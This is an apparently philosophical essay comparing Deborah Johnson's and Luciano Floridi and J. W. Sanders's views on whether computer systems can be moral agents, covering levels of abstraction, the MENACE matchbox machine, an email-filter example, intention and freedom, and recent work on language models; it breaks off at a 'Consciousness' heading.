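# Deborah G. Johnson and Luciano Floridi on whether computer systems can be moral agents

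## The two positions and where they come from

Computer ethicists and philosophers of technology ask whether a computer system can be a moral agent, an entity that can be the source of morally good or bad action. Adult humans are the standard case, but philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that some software qualifies although it has no mind. In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah G. Johnson argued that computer systems matter morally but are never moral agents by themselves, because what they do depends on the people who design and use them.

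Suppose an email filter learns from its user's corrections which messages to discard. One day it deletes a job offer, and the user misses the deadline for accepting. No programmer wrote a rule for that message, and the user trained the filter only to get rid of advertisements.

Floridi and Sanders would call this filter an artificial agent, their term for a human-made system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at a stated level of description. Because its actions can do good or harm, they would also call it a moral agent, and the source of this particular harm. Johnson does not discuss email filters, but her nearest case is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each one and learns which technique works best on which machine. After a while, neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it does this. Johnson thinks the learning makes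 no difference. She writes that the program is "part of an action but it is not alone an actor", and that people who release something they do not fully understand are taking a risk. By the same reasoning, the email filter is one component of an action that its makers and its user perform together. Johnson would call it a moral entity, meaning that its design and effects make a moral difference, but she would not call it an agent.

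Both sides can agree on every fact about the lost message and still disagree about whether to call the filter a moral agent. The label matters because it affects what people do next. Floridi thinks that with modern software the search for a guilty human being often fails, and that calling the filter a moral agent lets people identify the source of the harm and repair or remove it anyway. Johnson thinks the label is dangerous because it separates the machine's behaviour from the behaviour of the people behind it. She thinks it also encourages technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and nobody controls it, which gives people little reason to ask who chose the design.

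### Agents, patients and artificial evil

The two sides came to the question from different backgrounds. Floridi is a philosopher. Sanders trained as a mathematician and taught computing at Oxford, where he worked on the formal specification of hardware and software. In such work, one decides which features of a system count as observable before describing its behaviour, and he and Floridi brought this practice to ethics. Floridi calls his larger project the philosophy of information. Charles Ess, in *Luciano Floridi's philosophy of information and information ethics* (2008), describes it as an ontology in which information is primary. Information ethics, which follows from it, gives some moral standing to everything that exists, living or not.

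Johnson worked in the department of science, technology and society at the University of Virginia. Ess counts her, with Norbert Wiener, James Moor and Terrell Ward Bynum, among the people whose work computer ethics is built on. She draws on science and technology studies, a field that examines how institutions and social practices shape machines.

The counterpart of a moral agent is a moral patient, an entity that can be harmed or helped in a way that matters morally. An infant is a moral patient but not a moral agent, since nobody would hold it responsible for what it does. People often confuse the two when they talk about intelligent machines. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Thomas M. Powers describe a fascination with computers so intelligent that people would be reluctant to turn them off, which treats them as patients, and would also hold them responsible for good and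 evil deeds, which treats them as agents.

Floridi complains that ethics has enlarged the class of moral patients and neglected the class of moral agents. On what he calls the standard position, which he finds in Kant and in much Christian ethics, agents and patients are the same beings. Since the 1960s, environmental ethics has added animals and the rest of the natural world to the patients. Over the same period the class of agents has, if anything, shrunk, because secular philosophers no longer count supernatural beings, so individual humans have to answer for more and more. Business ethics did admit companies and governments as agents, but only if they could be broken down into identifiable people. Floridi objects to this condition and wants to admit organisations and software in their own right.

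The argument from balance is weak. The two classes need not grow together, and one can consistently hold that a forest can be wronged although only people can do wrong. The example of companies gives stronger support, because people already speak of a company as an agent even though it is not a single human being.

Floridi and Sanders took their first step towards software agents in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), three years before their main paper. Philosophers traditionally divide evils into moral ones, such as war and torture, and natural ones, such as floods and earthquakes. Floridi and Sanders pointed to cases that fit neither category, such as a computerised monitor that restarts during surgery because its software conflicts with other programs, putting the patient at greater risk until it is running again. They proposed a third category, artificial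 evil, for harm that comes from a human-made agent. These agents include some that do not regulate themselves, such as traffic and inflation, and some that do, such as robots, software viruses and webbots (programs that carry out tasks online without supervision).

Floridi and Sanders's definition of evil matters most for the later dispute. They hold that an action is evil if it can damage its patient severely and unnecessarily. Whether an action is evil therefore depends on what it can do to the patient, not on what went on inside the agent, so a source of evil can be mindless. Floridi and Sanders also count programs and data as patients. People first rank the possible states of the digital environment from better to worse, and the two call this ranking an entropy structure. An action is then evil if it can lead from one state to a worse one, and one can prove mathematically whether it can.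 The ranking itself remains a human judgement. Deleting data, for example, may be vandalism or useful tidying, depending on which data people want to keep.

Floridi and his co-author J. W. Sanders consider the objection that artificial evil is just moral evil committed indirectly, with the programmer to blame for the program as a creator god would be for floods. They accept this for traffic and pollution, which follow directly from what people do. But they reject it for self-regulating programs, comparing the makers to parents, who may deserve part of the blame for what a child does but do not normally inherit the child's sins. They add that the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not explain its play in chess terms.

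I̶t is a shaky comparison.

Children grow into people who can answer for themselves, but Floridi and Sanders doubted that anyone could build truly intelligent programs. They also compared programs to pets, and when a dog bites a neighbour, people expect its owner to answer for it.

### Johnson's two distinctions

Johnson begins by asking what kind of thing a computer is. She first distinguishes natural things from things that people make, though she admits that the line blurs. A hunter who throws a stick as a spear has turned a natural object into a tool, genetically modified food is partly natural and partly made by people, and human activity has altered most of the environment. But without the distinction, nobody could identify the human contribution to the world, and there would be no point in asking whether to slow global warming.

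The distinction between natural objects and artefacts matters for computers because moral philosophy, following Descartes, has treated both nature and machines as things that merely obey causal laws, and has left them out of ethics. Johnson grants that a stick, like a search engine, turns input into output. But the stick could not be otherwise, whereas somebody designed the search engine to respond as it does. She calls this built-in directedness the artefact's intentionality, without meaning that the artefact has a mind.

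Johnson's second distinction is between artefacts and technology. An artefact is the physical object, while technology is the artefact together with the social practices, relationships and knowledge that make it work and give it meaning. Scholars of technology call this combination a sociotechnical system. Johnson argues that the artefact considered alone is an abstraction, because seeing a computer as one separate thing requires mentally separating it from the work that produced it and the activities it serves. People tend to think the opposite, that the object is concrete and its social surroundings are vague.

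The email filter illustrates Johnson's point. Its code can lose someone a job only because a company wrote it, a user trained it, employers email offers with deadlines, and everyone involved treats silence as a refusal. Johnson extends the claim to all future machines, which she says will be direct or indirect products of human decisions, however independently they behave.

This is a good reason to study the whole system, but a weaker one for denying that one part of it is an agent. A surgeon considered apart from hospitals, medical schools and colleagues is also an abstraction, and surgeons are moral agents. So Johnson needs another difference between people and programs. She finds it in intending to act, a mental state that she traces to human freedom.

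### What both sides accept

Neither Johnson nor Floridi thinks that computers lie outside morality. Johnson complains that the debate pushes people to claim either that computers are moral agents or that they have no moral character at all, and she rejects both claims. She credits her opponents with seeing how much power computer systems have. Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, grants that many artificial agents are not moral agents and denies ever attributing moral responsibility to any of them. Both want designers to take more care, and Floridi suggests that people should perhaps never build certain kinds of artefact.

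Floridi gives an example from September 2008, when Google News picked up an undated reprint of a 2002 article about the risk that United Airlines would go bankrupt. Other aggregators spread the story, it became a headline on Bloomberg, and automated trading programs reacted. The airline's shares fell from $12 to $3 before closing that day at $9.62. Floridi thinks this leaves no doubt that artificial agents can do evil. Johnson could use the episode equally well to support her position, because the damage depended on a missing date, several news services and firms that had set their programs to trade on headlines, and it is hard to say which single artefact the agent would be. Floridi can answer that an agent may have many parts, such as a company or a tank with its crew, but this brings his position closer to her idea of a sociotechnical system.

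### How far they answered each other

The two sides were in contact before 2004, and Floridi and Sanders were the first to criticize the other. In 1999 Johnson published an essay, in a journal issue that Floridi edited, on whether computer ethics deals with unique problems. She thought that computers produce new species of familiar moral issues, and that "ethical issues are always about human beings". Floridi and Sanders quoted the passage at length in 2001 as the conservative view of the field. They objected that this view does not settle which ethical theory to extend to computers, and that merely extending an old theory would never have revealed artificial evil. A first draft of their paper had appeared in conference proceedings that Johnson co-edited.

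*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* followed in 2004 with the full case for moral agency without a mind, and its reference list contains nothing by Johnson. In her 2006 paper, subtitled "Moral entities but not moral agents", Johnson argues against everyone who would give computers moral agency, and discusses Floridi and Sanders in a footnote and one paragraph. She agrees with them that the level at which one describes a computer matters, but replies that levels which hide the designers and users are irrelevant to this debate.

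Johnson and Keith W. Miller criticized Floridi's position directly in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), published in a special issue of *Ethics and Information Technology* on Floridi's work. According to Ess's summary, they accused Floridi and Sanders of confusing claims made at two different levels of description, and warned that talk of artificial moral agents would obscure human responsibility.

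Floridi replied in the same issue, with some heat. He calls the article a caricature and refers readers to another contributor, Alison Adam, for his real views. He spends much of the reply disowning opinions. He does not believe that computational models capture reality, or that a machine that achieves the same result as a person must work in the same way, and he writes that he knows he and a dishwasher wash dishes differently. He also rejects the claim that human convention decides whether a process counts as moral action, since no agreement could settle whether abusing a child does.

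Apart from his disclaimers, Floridi makes two arguments. He says his artificial agents are autonomous at a stated level of description, so a critic has to offer a better level. He also argues that explaining autonomous agency by freedom and intentionality explains something obscure by something more obscure. This second argument does count against Johnson's position, because in 2006 she herself had called the freedom behind human action "somewhat mysterious".

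Floridi gives a better answer to Johnson a few pages earlier, in his reply to *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008), another article that Keith Miller co-wrote. Floridi says that he agrees with it entirely, but then qualifies this. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that a program which cannot modify its own governing table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi doubts that tracing behaviour back to a designer is enough to rule out moral agency. Neuroscience might one day trace human behaviour back to its causes in a similar way, and by the same reasoning there would then be no moral agents at all. Anyone who relies on the designer's part in what a program does, as Johnson does, has to explain why the causes of human actions count differently.

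Ess left open whether Johnson and Miller would accept that they had missed the point. Over the next decade, Johnson developed her view with other co-authors. In 2014, Floridi published a revision of the 2004 paper that responds to objections similar to hers about intention and freedom, but does not name her in its main text.

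## How levels of abstraction decide what counts as an agent

Floridi and Sanders base their case for software agents on what they call the method of abstraction, which involves fixing the observable features first. Floridi thinks that disputes about words such as "life", "intelligence" and "agent" make no progress because people skip this step. He cites Alan Turing as someone who took it. In 1950 Turing avoided defining intelligence by fixing what a judge would observe, a conversation through a computer interface, and then stating what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent under those conditions.

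### Observables, levels and states

An observable is a variable that can hold one declared kind of data, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. For the email filter, one observable might be the folder where a message ends up, with "inbox" and "bin" as its possible values. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

Floridi illustrates levels of abstraction with an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, a collector, mentions its anti-theft device and its single previous owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, mentions the replacement engine. Carole, an economist, mentions the price of spare parts. They are probably talking about a car, and each describes it correctly at a different level. If Delia joins them and considers everything that Anne and Ben do, her level is lower, meaning more detailed, than either of theirs.

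A system's state is the set of values of all its observables at one moment, and a transition is a change from one state to another. A transition is external if it takes input from the surroundings or gives output to them, and otherwise internal. The same change can be either, depending on the level of abstraction. Suppose an observer records a car's speed but not its accelerator pedal or its fuel. Speeding up to 60 miles per hour then looks like an internal transition. If the observer also records the pedal, the change becomes external, because the car is responding to the driver pressing it. A system can also look unpredictable at one level only because that level omits the observables that determine what happens next.

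### From an earthquake to an agent

To find the right level for agents, Floridi starts with a human being called Jan. At the first level, LoA1, an observer notes only that Jan starts a change in the surroundings or exerts power on them. An earthquake does that too, so LoA1 leaves out too much. Floridi therefore adds three criteria to form a richer level, LoA2.

An entity is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it, which requires at least two states. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so an observer could describe it as learning from experience.

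An observer has to judge whether something is interactive, autonomous and adaptable from the chosen observables alone. For example, a rock does not interact with anything in thirty seconds of ordinary video, but it does over a period long enough to show erosion.

### The matchbox machine

Floridi's main example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which the computer scientist Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position the machine can face on its turn. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for legal moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the move it stands for.

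After each game, the operator updates every box the machine used. The operator removes the bead for the move played after a loss, adds another like it after a draw, and adds three after a win. If 4 of the 12 beads in a box stand for the centre square, the machine has a 4/12 (33%) chance of playing there. If it plays the centre and loses, the chance falls to 3/11 (27%). After a draw the chance rises to 5/13 (38%), and after a win to 7/15 (47%). Over many games, losing moves disappear from the boxes until the machine never loses.

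Floridi describes this machine at three levels.

| Level | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board at each turn and the result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tournament | A long series of games and results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | The games, the boxes and the written instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An observer cannot tell from a single game that the machine's way of playing changes, but can tell from ordinary statistics over a tournament. At the system level, the observer can also see the beads. The contents of a box determine the odds of each move, and past results determine those contents under instructions that never change. What looked like a change in the rule is a change of state under a fixed rule, so Floridi concludes that the machine does not adapt.

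Floridi is not quite consistent about adaptability. When he defines it, he says it may follow from the other two criteria if an agent stores its transition rules in its own state, where the observer can see them. MENACE seems to be such a case at the system level, yet he denies that it adapts at that level, and his argument about software depends on this denial.

SmartPaint, a coating that reveals dangerous vibrations in a structure, follows the same pattern. An observer who records both the vibrations and the paint's electrical properties sees an agent, while one who also has a model of how the paint works sees a response to input. At the first level, the paint on a bridge would even be a moral agent if a missed fracture can kill people, which is a lot to accept. Floridi does set a limit. He says that most things are not agents at any level, and gives the example of a magnetic strip that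 holds a knife to a kitchen wall.

Floridi thinks the tournament level, which conceals the code, is the appropriate one because it matches the position of most software users. People who used early programs could read the code if they were interested, but today's users download applications that the seller bars them from looking inside.

This makes agency depend on a commercial arrangement. If the filter's maker published the code, the appropriate level of abstraction would change and the filter might stop being an agent, although it would sort mail as before. The maker's own engineers could already see the code. Floridi can accept this, because he holds that "there can be no absolute LoA-free form of identification". But the result is awkward for ethics, because the people best placed to prevent the harm have the least reason to see the filter as an agent.

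Machine learning gives him a better reason than secrecy does. Luthra (2018) points out in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?* that nobody can explain why most machine-learning methods succeed at their tasks. The full view may therefore be of little use even to the people who have it. But Floridi's rule about MENACE depends on what an observer can see, whether or not the observer understands it.

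### The morality threshold

Floridi calls an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and he counts any agent capable of such an action as a moral agent. To judge whether the agent is good or bad, he uses a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a given level of abstraction and returns a single value. The agent is morally good as long as that value never exceeds a tolerance people have agreed on beforehand.

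For the email filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it misplaces. If people set the tolerance at 2%, a filter that misplaces 15 out of 1,000 messages (1.5%) is morally good, and one that misplaces 25 (2.5%) is morally bad. In 2001 Floridi and Sanders were stricter and counted any wrongly filtered message as a bad action. Floridi thinks a percentage is more realistic for a program that keeps learning.

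The percentage also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is. One mistake in 1,000 messages is 0.1%, so the filter remains morally good even if its user lost a job offer, and a career, because of that mistake. A better function could give a job offer more weight than a newsletter, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

Floridi says that people set the tolerance by "exercising ethical judgements", so the moral decision comes before the calculation. The calculation can then measure something quite far from morality. In one of his examples, which he admits is a little contrived, a system like MENACE plays the opponent in a commercial computer game. On his account, it behaves unethically if it still loses after enough time to learn, because an easy opponent could ruin sales, though most people would call that a product defect.

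The function is also harder to write when the agent's work is more varied. Luthra imagines a kitchen robot that must answer requests, cook, clean and not kill the family's pets. It is far from obvious how to combine these into one value, and Luthra concludes that such a machine would need some capacity for moral reasoning of its own.

### What the narrow levels leave out

Johnson considers a level of abstraction irrelevant to moral agency if it separates a machine from its designers, its users and the social practices around it. Her simplest case is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Someone who observed only the field would see a device that works without any human help. But people designed it to explode under pressure, and soldiers chose where to put it. None of them meant to kill that child, yet their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off.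 Johnson thinks calling the mine autonomous makes it look like a natural object, and so morally neutral.

Floridi would not call the landmine an agent, because it does not adapt. Johnson responds with the example of a program that plants worms in other people's computers and gets better at it. She writes that even such a program "learns as it was programmed to learn". Floridi reaches much the same conclusion about MENACE at a level of abstraction that includes its matchboxes. Johnson would also want the description to include Michie, who designed MENACE, and whoever draws the beads.

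Adding people to the description does not by itself help Johnson. Suppose an observer of the email filter adds its designers and its user to the list of observables but still leaves out the code. The filter still exchanges messages with its surroundings, changes its state and sorts differently after corrections, so it remains an agent by Floridi's three criteria, and the people are further agents beside it. Johnson therefore has to reject the criteria themselves. She does so in her case against the narrow levels, which rests on her view that action requires an intention to act and that no computer has one.

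In 2008, Johnson and Miller accepted that levels of abstraction are useful for particular purposes, but denied that choosing one can settle whether computers are moral agents. They relied on interpretive flexibility, the idea in science and technology studies that a new technology has no fixed meaning until its makers, users and other groups settle on one. Luthra illustrates this with the electronic synthesizer. In the 1960s, Bob Moog and Don Buchla independently built similar machines, but Moog gave his a piano-style keyboard, while Buchla, who wanted a new kind of instrument, used touch pads. Moog's version prevailed, partly because of consumers and existing standards.

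Johnson and Miller think the meaning of "artificial agent" is still open, so they argue that people should ask what to "make" of such systems instead of whether the systems really are moral agents. They favor describing computers in ways that keep them tied to the people who create and use them, because they think a level of abstraction that hides those people is dangerous in discussions of responsibility.

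Interpretive flexibility alone does not favour this answer, because if the meaning is still open, Floridi and Sanders are as free to propose one as their critics are to resist it. The argument therefore depends on whether the danger is real, which requires predicting what people will do once they call machines agents. Luthra predicts the opposite, that treating machines as if they were moral agents will make people notice how much responsibility the machines' designers carry. Timaite and Castelle (2025) point out in *Agents Without Agency* that companies may have an incentive to convince the public that AI models are agents, since this can shift blame from the company to an opaque neural network. That incentive makes the danger more plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a record of companies escaping blame in this way.

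### Ranking the levels

Floridi denies that his method lets people pick whatever level suits them. He says people can compare levels and rank the resulting descriptions by how informative, coherent, elegant and explanatory they are, and by how well they fit the data.

These standards do not obviously support his view. MENACE is not an agent at the system level, but that level is the more informative and explanatory one, because it gives the exact odds of the next move and explains where they came from. The tournament level may be more elegant, but it shows only that the machine is improving.

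Floridi has a reason for not always choosing the most detailed level. Human beings are the standard moral agents, so any suitable level has to count them as agents. A complete description of a brain might not do so, if it showed that every change in behaviour was a fixed response to earlier states and inputs. The requirement to count humans as agents does not weigh against Johnson, because her wider description meets it too.

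The ranking therefore has to depend on a purpose. A user deciding whether to switch the filter off needs only its record of sorted messages, while the engineer who repairs it needs the code. A regulator investigating why such filters keep losing job offers needs to know, among other things, how the company tested its product and what it told its customers. Floridi wants to identify the source of the harm and stop it, which suits the user's level. Johnson and Miller want to keep attention on the people who could have built something else. The method can be used to rank levels for either purpose, but not to choose which purpose should decide who is a moral agent.

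Grodzinsky and colleagues accept the method and look at programs from the designer's side. They use the labels LoA1 and LoA2 differently from Floridi, for the user's view and the designer's view respectively. At the designer's level, the key feature is the table that controls the program, which may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. A program with an unmodifiable table is visibly different from a human being at this level, even if a user could not tell. They argue that the designer still has strong moral responsibility even when the table is fully modifiable and the program is capable of what they call learning* and intentionality*. The asterisks distinguish these from the human versions.

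Their division suits learning machines better than a yes-or-no judgment about adaptability. MENACE seems to belong in the middle, because playing games changes its beads but never the instructions for adding and removing them.

### Language models

Philosophers now apply the three criteria to language models, and the level of abstraction matters as much as it did for the matchboxes. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems fall short on autonomy and adaptability because they pursue objectives that people specified and do not learn from experience in real time. A bacterium does better because it continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive.

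This is a stricter test than Floridi's, since he does not require an agent to have goals of its own. The claim about learning also depends on what the observer can see. An assistant might run on a language model whose weights, the numbers set in training, no longer change, but keep notes on its work. In a single exchange, nobody could tell whether it adapts. A user who corrects it on Monday and sees it avoid the mistake on Friday would say that it does. An engineer who can see the weights and the notes would find the same fixed calculation applied to a longer input. Formosa and colleagues' denial fits the engineer's view much better than the user's.

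The meaning of "autonomy" has shifted as well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes it as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. For Floridi, autonomy is the ability to change state from within, which a program can have even while a person supervises everything it does. The survey includes a proposal to measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user. That measurement requires a level of abstraction that includes the user, so current practice has moved towards Johnson's position on this point.

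Another worry is that the criteria are too broad. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus arm also meets all three. The arms contain about three-fifths of the animal's nervous system. When an octopus fetches an object, the arm's own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Yet the arm's behaviour makes sense only as part of what the octopus is doing, and Figà-Talamanca thinks AI systems depend in the same way on their users or on a wider sociotechnical system.

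The example strengthens Johnson's case because nobody designed the octopus, so the argument does not rely on a designer. But being part of a larger system cannot be enough to rule out agency, because Floridi counts a company as an agent and its employees are agents too. The difference may be that employees have purposes of their own, but Floridi deliberately left goals out of his criteria.

With language models, it can be unclear which system is being observed. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to stop treating language-model agents as normal agents, says that they seem to more than satisfy the usual criteria but face an identity crisis. The system in question might be the trained model, one conversation with it, or the program that runs it and stores its notes. Each has a different list of observables, so the verdict on adaptability will also differ.

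Machine-learning researchers have also reached a position close to Floridi's general one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments about things like where the system ends and its environment begins. The paper calls these commitments arbitrary, which goes further than Floridi, who thinks some levels are better than others. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. It instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with genuine agency possible only in the highest.

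Floridi has a partial reply to that objection. Once people have fixed a level, whether a system counts as an agent no longer depends on opinion. Anyone who records enough of MENACE's games can check whether its play changes. People can still dispute the choice of level, and Johnson and Miller directed their criticism at that choice.

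## Whether a moral agent needs mental states

Floridi's three criteria describe how an entity behaves and leave out what, if anything, it thinks or wants. Johnson rejects them for that reason. She starts from the standard account of moral agency, which she finds in both traditional and contemporary philosophy. On this account, an action is outward behaviour that comes from the agent's mental states. We can explain a sneeze only by its causes, but we can also explain why someone fired a gun by giving the person's reasons, meaning what the person believed, wanted and intended.

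### The five conditions

Johnson lists five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action open to moral evaluation. The table applies them to her example, in which John fires a gun at Mary, and to the email filter that deleted a job offer.

| Condition | John | The email filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent has mental states, including an intending to act, which together make up a reason for acting | He believes Mary is about to do something reprehensible, wants her to stop and intends to stop her | It has no mental states, so it has no intending to act |
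| 2. The agent does something outwardly | He pulls the trigger | It moves a message to the bin |
| 3. The agent's internal state causes what it does | His reasons make him pull the trigger | Its settings make it move the message |
| 4. The behaviour has an outward effect | The gun fires | The offer disappears from the inbox |
| 5. The effect falls on a moral patient | The bullet can harm Mary | The user loses a job |

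Johnson thinks computers meet the last four conditions "with little difficulty". Changes inside a machine can put an offensive image on a screen or turn off a patient's life support. She considers the objection that a computer has no real inside because all its states are physical, and answers that human brain states are physical too. Whether computers can be moral agents therefore depends on the first condition.

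Johnson gives two reasons why computers don't qualify as moral agents. They have no mental states, and even if someone interpreted their internal states as mental, none of these would be an intention to act. Most of the debate has been about the first reason, but Johnson thinks the second deserves more attention.

To show what an intending to act adds, Johnson introduces Jack, who has the same beliefs and desires as John. Jack also thinks Mary is about to do something reprehensible, wants her to stop and sees a gun at hand, but he does not shoot. According to Johnson, John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and John's intending came from his freedom.

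The example makes it plausible that beliefs and desires do not determine what a person does. It does not show that freedom made the difference, because Jack might have steadier nerves. If nothing made the difference, the result looks like chance, and machines can also act by chance. Two copies of MENACE, the matchbox machine, can hold the same beads and still play different moves from the same position, but nobody would say that either had exercised its freedom. Johnson needs something that is neither an ordinary cause nor chance, and she admits that it is mysterious.

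Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, point out that Johnson seems to assume a contested theory of free will. It holds that people are free, and that they could not be if earlier events determined everything they do. Compatibilists think a person can act freely even if earlier events determined the action, for instance by acting on their own reasons. If they are right, a fully deterministic machine could still meet the requirement of freedom.

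### The hospital case

Floridi and Sanders reject the standard account, since they require only that an agent's actions can cause moral good or evil. Floridi says this requirement only identifies whose actions people can judge, and doesn't commit him to judging those actions by their results or by the intentions behind them.

Floridi supports the criterion with a thought experiment. A security camera records two entities, H and W, at work in a hospital. Both respond to a patient by recording facts about her health. Both decide for themselves when to change the room's temperature, and both revise their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. They are therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Suppose that H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is an artificial agent. He argues that anyone who cannot tell which is which should accept that both are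 moral agents.

An opponent might say that the camera misses something essential, such as goals. Floridi replies that programs can pursue goals, so adding goals to the observables would not distinguish H from W. He leaves goals out because he also wants to describe the moral effects of groups and institutions.

A second objection is that a moral agent must intend its actions and be aware of them. Floridi answers that this assumes a kind of access to other minds that nobody can guarantee in practice. He thinks intentions matter later, when people ask whether the agent was responsible. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would count human beings as moral agents even if they were zombies without feelings or intentions.

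Johnson's paper contains an answer to the point about zombies. She notes that even utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, urge people to choose by a particular principle, and so presume that people can choose. Floridi is right that one can rank the results of a zombie's behaviour, just as one can rank the results of a flood, but a theory about what to do also needs someone who can follow its advice.

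Floridi's reply to the objection about freedom is his least convincing. He says that artificial agents are free in the sense that they are not deterministic and could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. By his own method, however, a system can look unpredictable at one level and predictable at a more detailed one. The email filter's user would then consider it free, while its engineer would not. Floridi also assumes, in saying "if they had chosen differently," that programs choose, which Johnson denies.

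The hospital case has a similar gap, because it assumes that whatever the camera cannot record is irrelevant to moral agency. The camera would not show whether H misread a label or wanted the patient dead, and most people would regard that as the most important fact about the death. Floridi can say that this fact concerns responsibility and not moral agency, but the video does not show that. He has to assume it beforehand, and it is the point in dispute.

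But Johnson also has to explain why a hidden difference between H and W matters to moral agency. A blood test would distinguish them too, and nobody thinks that having blood makes someone a moral agent. She argues again that mental states matter, and blood does not, because morality makes no sense without freedom.

### From "no way of knowing" to "never"

Johnson considers the suggestion that some computers might be free because they are not deterministic. Neural networks, for example, learn to behave in ways their programmers do not understand. She replies that people and computers are embodied differently, so "we have no way of knowing" whether their indeterminism is similar in the way that matters morally. Yet she concludes that computers "can never be" moral agents.

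Johnson's premise supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody could establish that a computer is a moral agent. People cannot inspect one another's freedom either, and presumably credit each other with it because they are built alike. That machines are built differently is a sensible reason to hesitate before crediting them with freedom, but it does not prove that they lack it. Given such uncertainty, Behdadi and Munthe would rather treat some entities as moral agents by mistake than exclude a real one.

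Another defence of the word "never" draws on Johnson's full claim, that computers can never be "autonomous, independent" moral agents, and on her view that people will always have made them, directly or indirectly. This defence relies on her account of how artefacts take part in human action.

### Designer, artefact and user

Johnson argues that the intentionality designers build into an artefact remains latent until a user supplies an input. She calls the designer, artefact and user a triad of intentionality that acts as one. In her view, only the people have mental states, but the artefact contributes something of its own. She compares the artefact to a prosthetic.

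This lets Johnson criticise an artefact without blaming it. A landmine that kills a child has a narrow and indiscriminate intentionality, because enough pressure from any source sets it off. A mine that disarmed itself after a year would be a different moral entity, even if the soldiers who laid it had the same plans.

Johnson applies the same analysis to her worm-planting program, which "learns as it was programmed to learn". That phrase accurately describes the training procedure for today's models, but it does not explain much of what they learn. A neural network's engineers write the training procedure, select the data and define what counts as success. The procedure then adjusts a vast number of weights, and no engineer specifies how the finished model will answer a particular request. Johnson's program also has a fixed aim and learns only how to achieve it, whereas a language model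 learns from text that people wrote for many other purposes and can pick up habits that nobody wanted.

Johnson can extend the triad to include the people who wrote the text and those who rated the model's answers. But intentions explain less here than in the case of the landmine. The mine explodes under pressure because its designer meant it to, but the designers' intention to build a language model does not explain the model's unwanted habit. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold designers responsible for learning programs, yet they granted in 2008 that after enough learning the designer's original intentions may no longer be discernible at any level of abstraction.

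Being made by humans does not by itself rule out moral agency either. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, compares a child's DNA to software and hardware, and its upbringing to outside instructions, yet children grow into moral agents. Johnson can answer that children become free and programs do not, but then she cannot use the triad to show that computers will never be moral agents without relying on the claim about freedom that she was unable to prove.

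### Intentional states in a computer

Thomas Powers helped write the version of the standard account that Johnson uses. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, describes an unpublished 2004 paper in which Johnson and Powers counted even speed bumps as moral agents. They reasoned that designers direct speed bumps at cars and that speed bumps enforce a moral rule. They wanted to draw attention to the moral consequences of design. By 2006 Johnson was calling computers moral entities rather than moral agents. Powers came to think that future computers could be moral agents in the full sense.

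Powers accepts that an agent must act for reasons of its own, but denies that only living things can have such reasons. An intentional state is a state that is about something, such as a belief about rain. He distinguishes external intentional states, which people put into sentences, maps and tools, from internal ones, which belong to the agent and cause its behaviour. A shovel has the external kind, because its handle reflects the designer's idea of a human hand. He thinks some computers could have both kinds.

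Suppose a computer represents that Jones is at certain coordinates and that he is to be killed, and then issues a command to use lethal force. If those states cause Jones's death while the software is working normally, Powers would be inclined to call the computer a moral agent. He would not if an electrical surge had triggered the weapon.

Powers answers the objection that nobody can find reasons in a computer's circuits by arguing that nobody can find them in neurons either. A brain scan might help a scientist explain a person's strange behaviour, but it would not show the person's reasons. Powers assumes that whatever made human beings moral agents is physical, so a computer would not necessarily lack it.

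Powers is less persuasive on whether a computer's states would really be its own. He says he can think of no evidence anyone could have that these states mean nothing to the computer. But one could say the same about a thermostat, and a lack of evidence against a claim is not evidence for it. Powers also argues that intentional states do not require consciousness, because a book has content without being conscious. By his own distinction, however, a book has only the external kind of intentionality, so this example cannot show that the internal kind is possible without consciousness.

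Johnson and Powers, who are former co-authors, both think an agent must intend to act. Johnson thinks this intention comes from a freedom that nobody can fully explain, while Powers thinks it is one more state of a physical system. Anyone who doubts that freedom is left with Johnson's other reason for denying that computers are moral agents, which is that they have no mental states. She says less in support of this reason. She argues that people use mental language about computers only as a metaphor, and that a model of moral thought is not moral thought.

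### Consciousness

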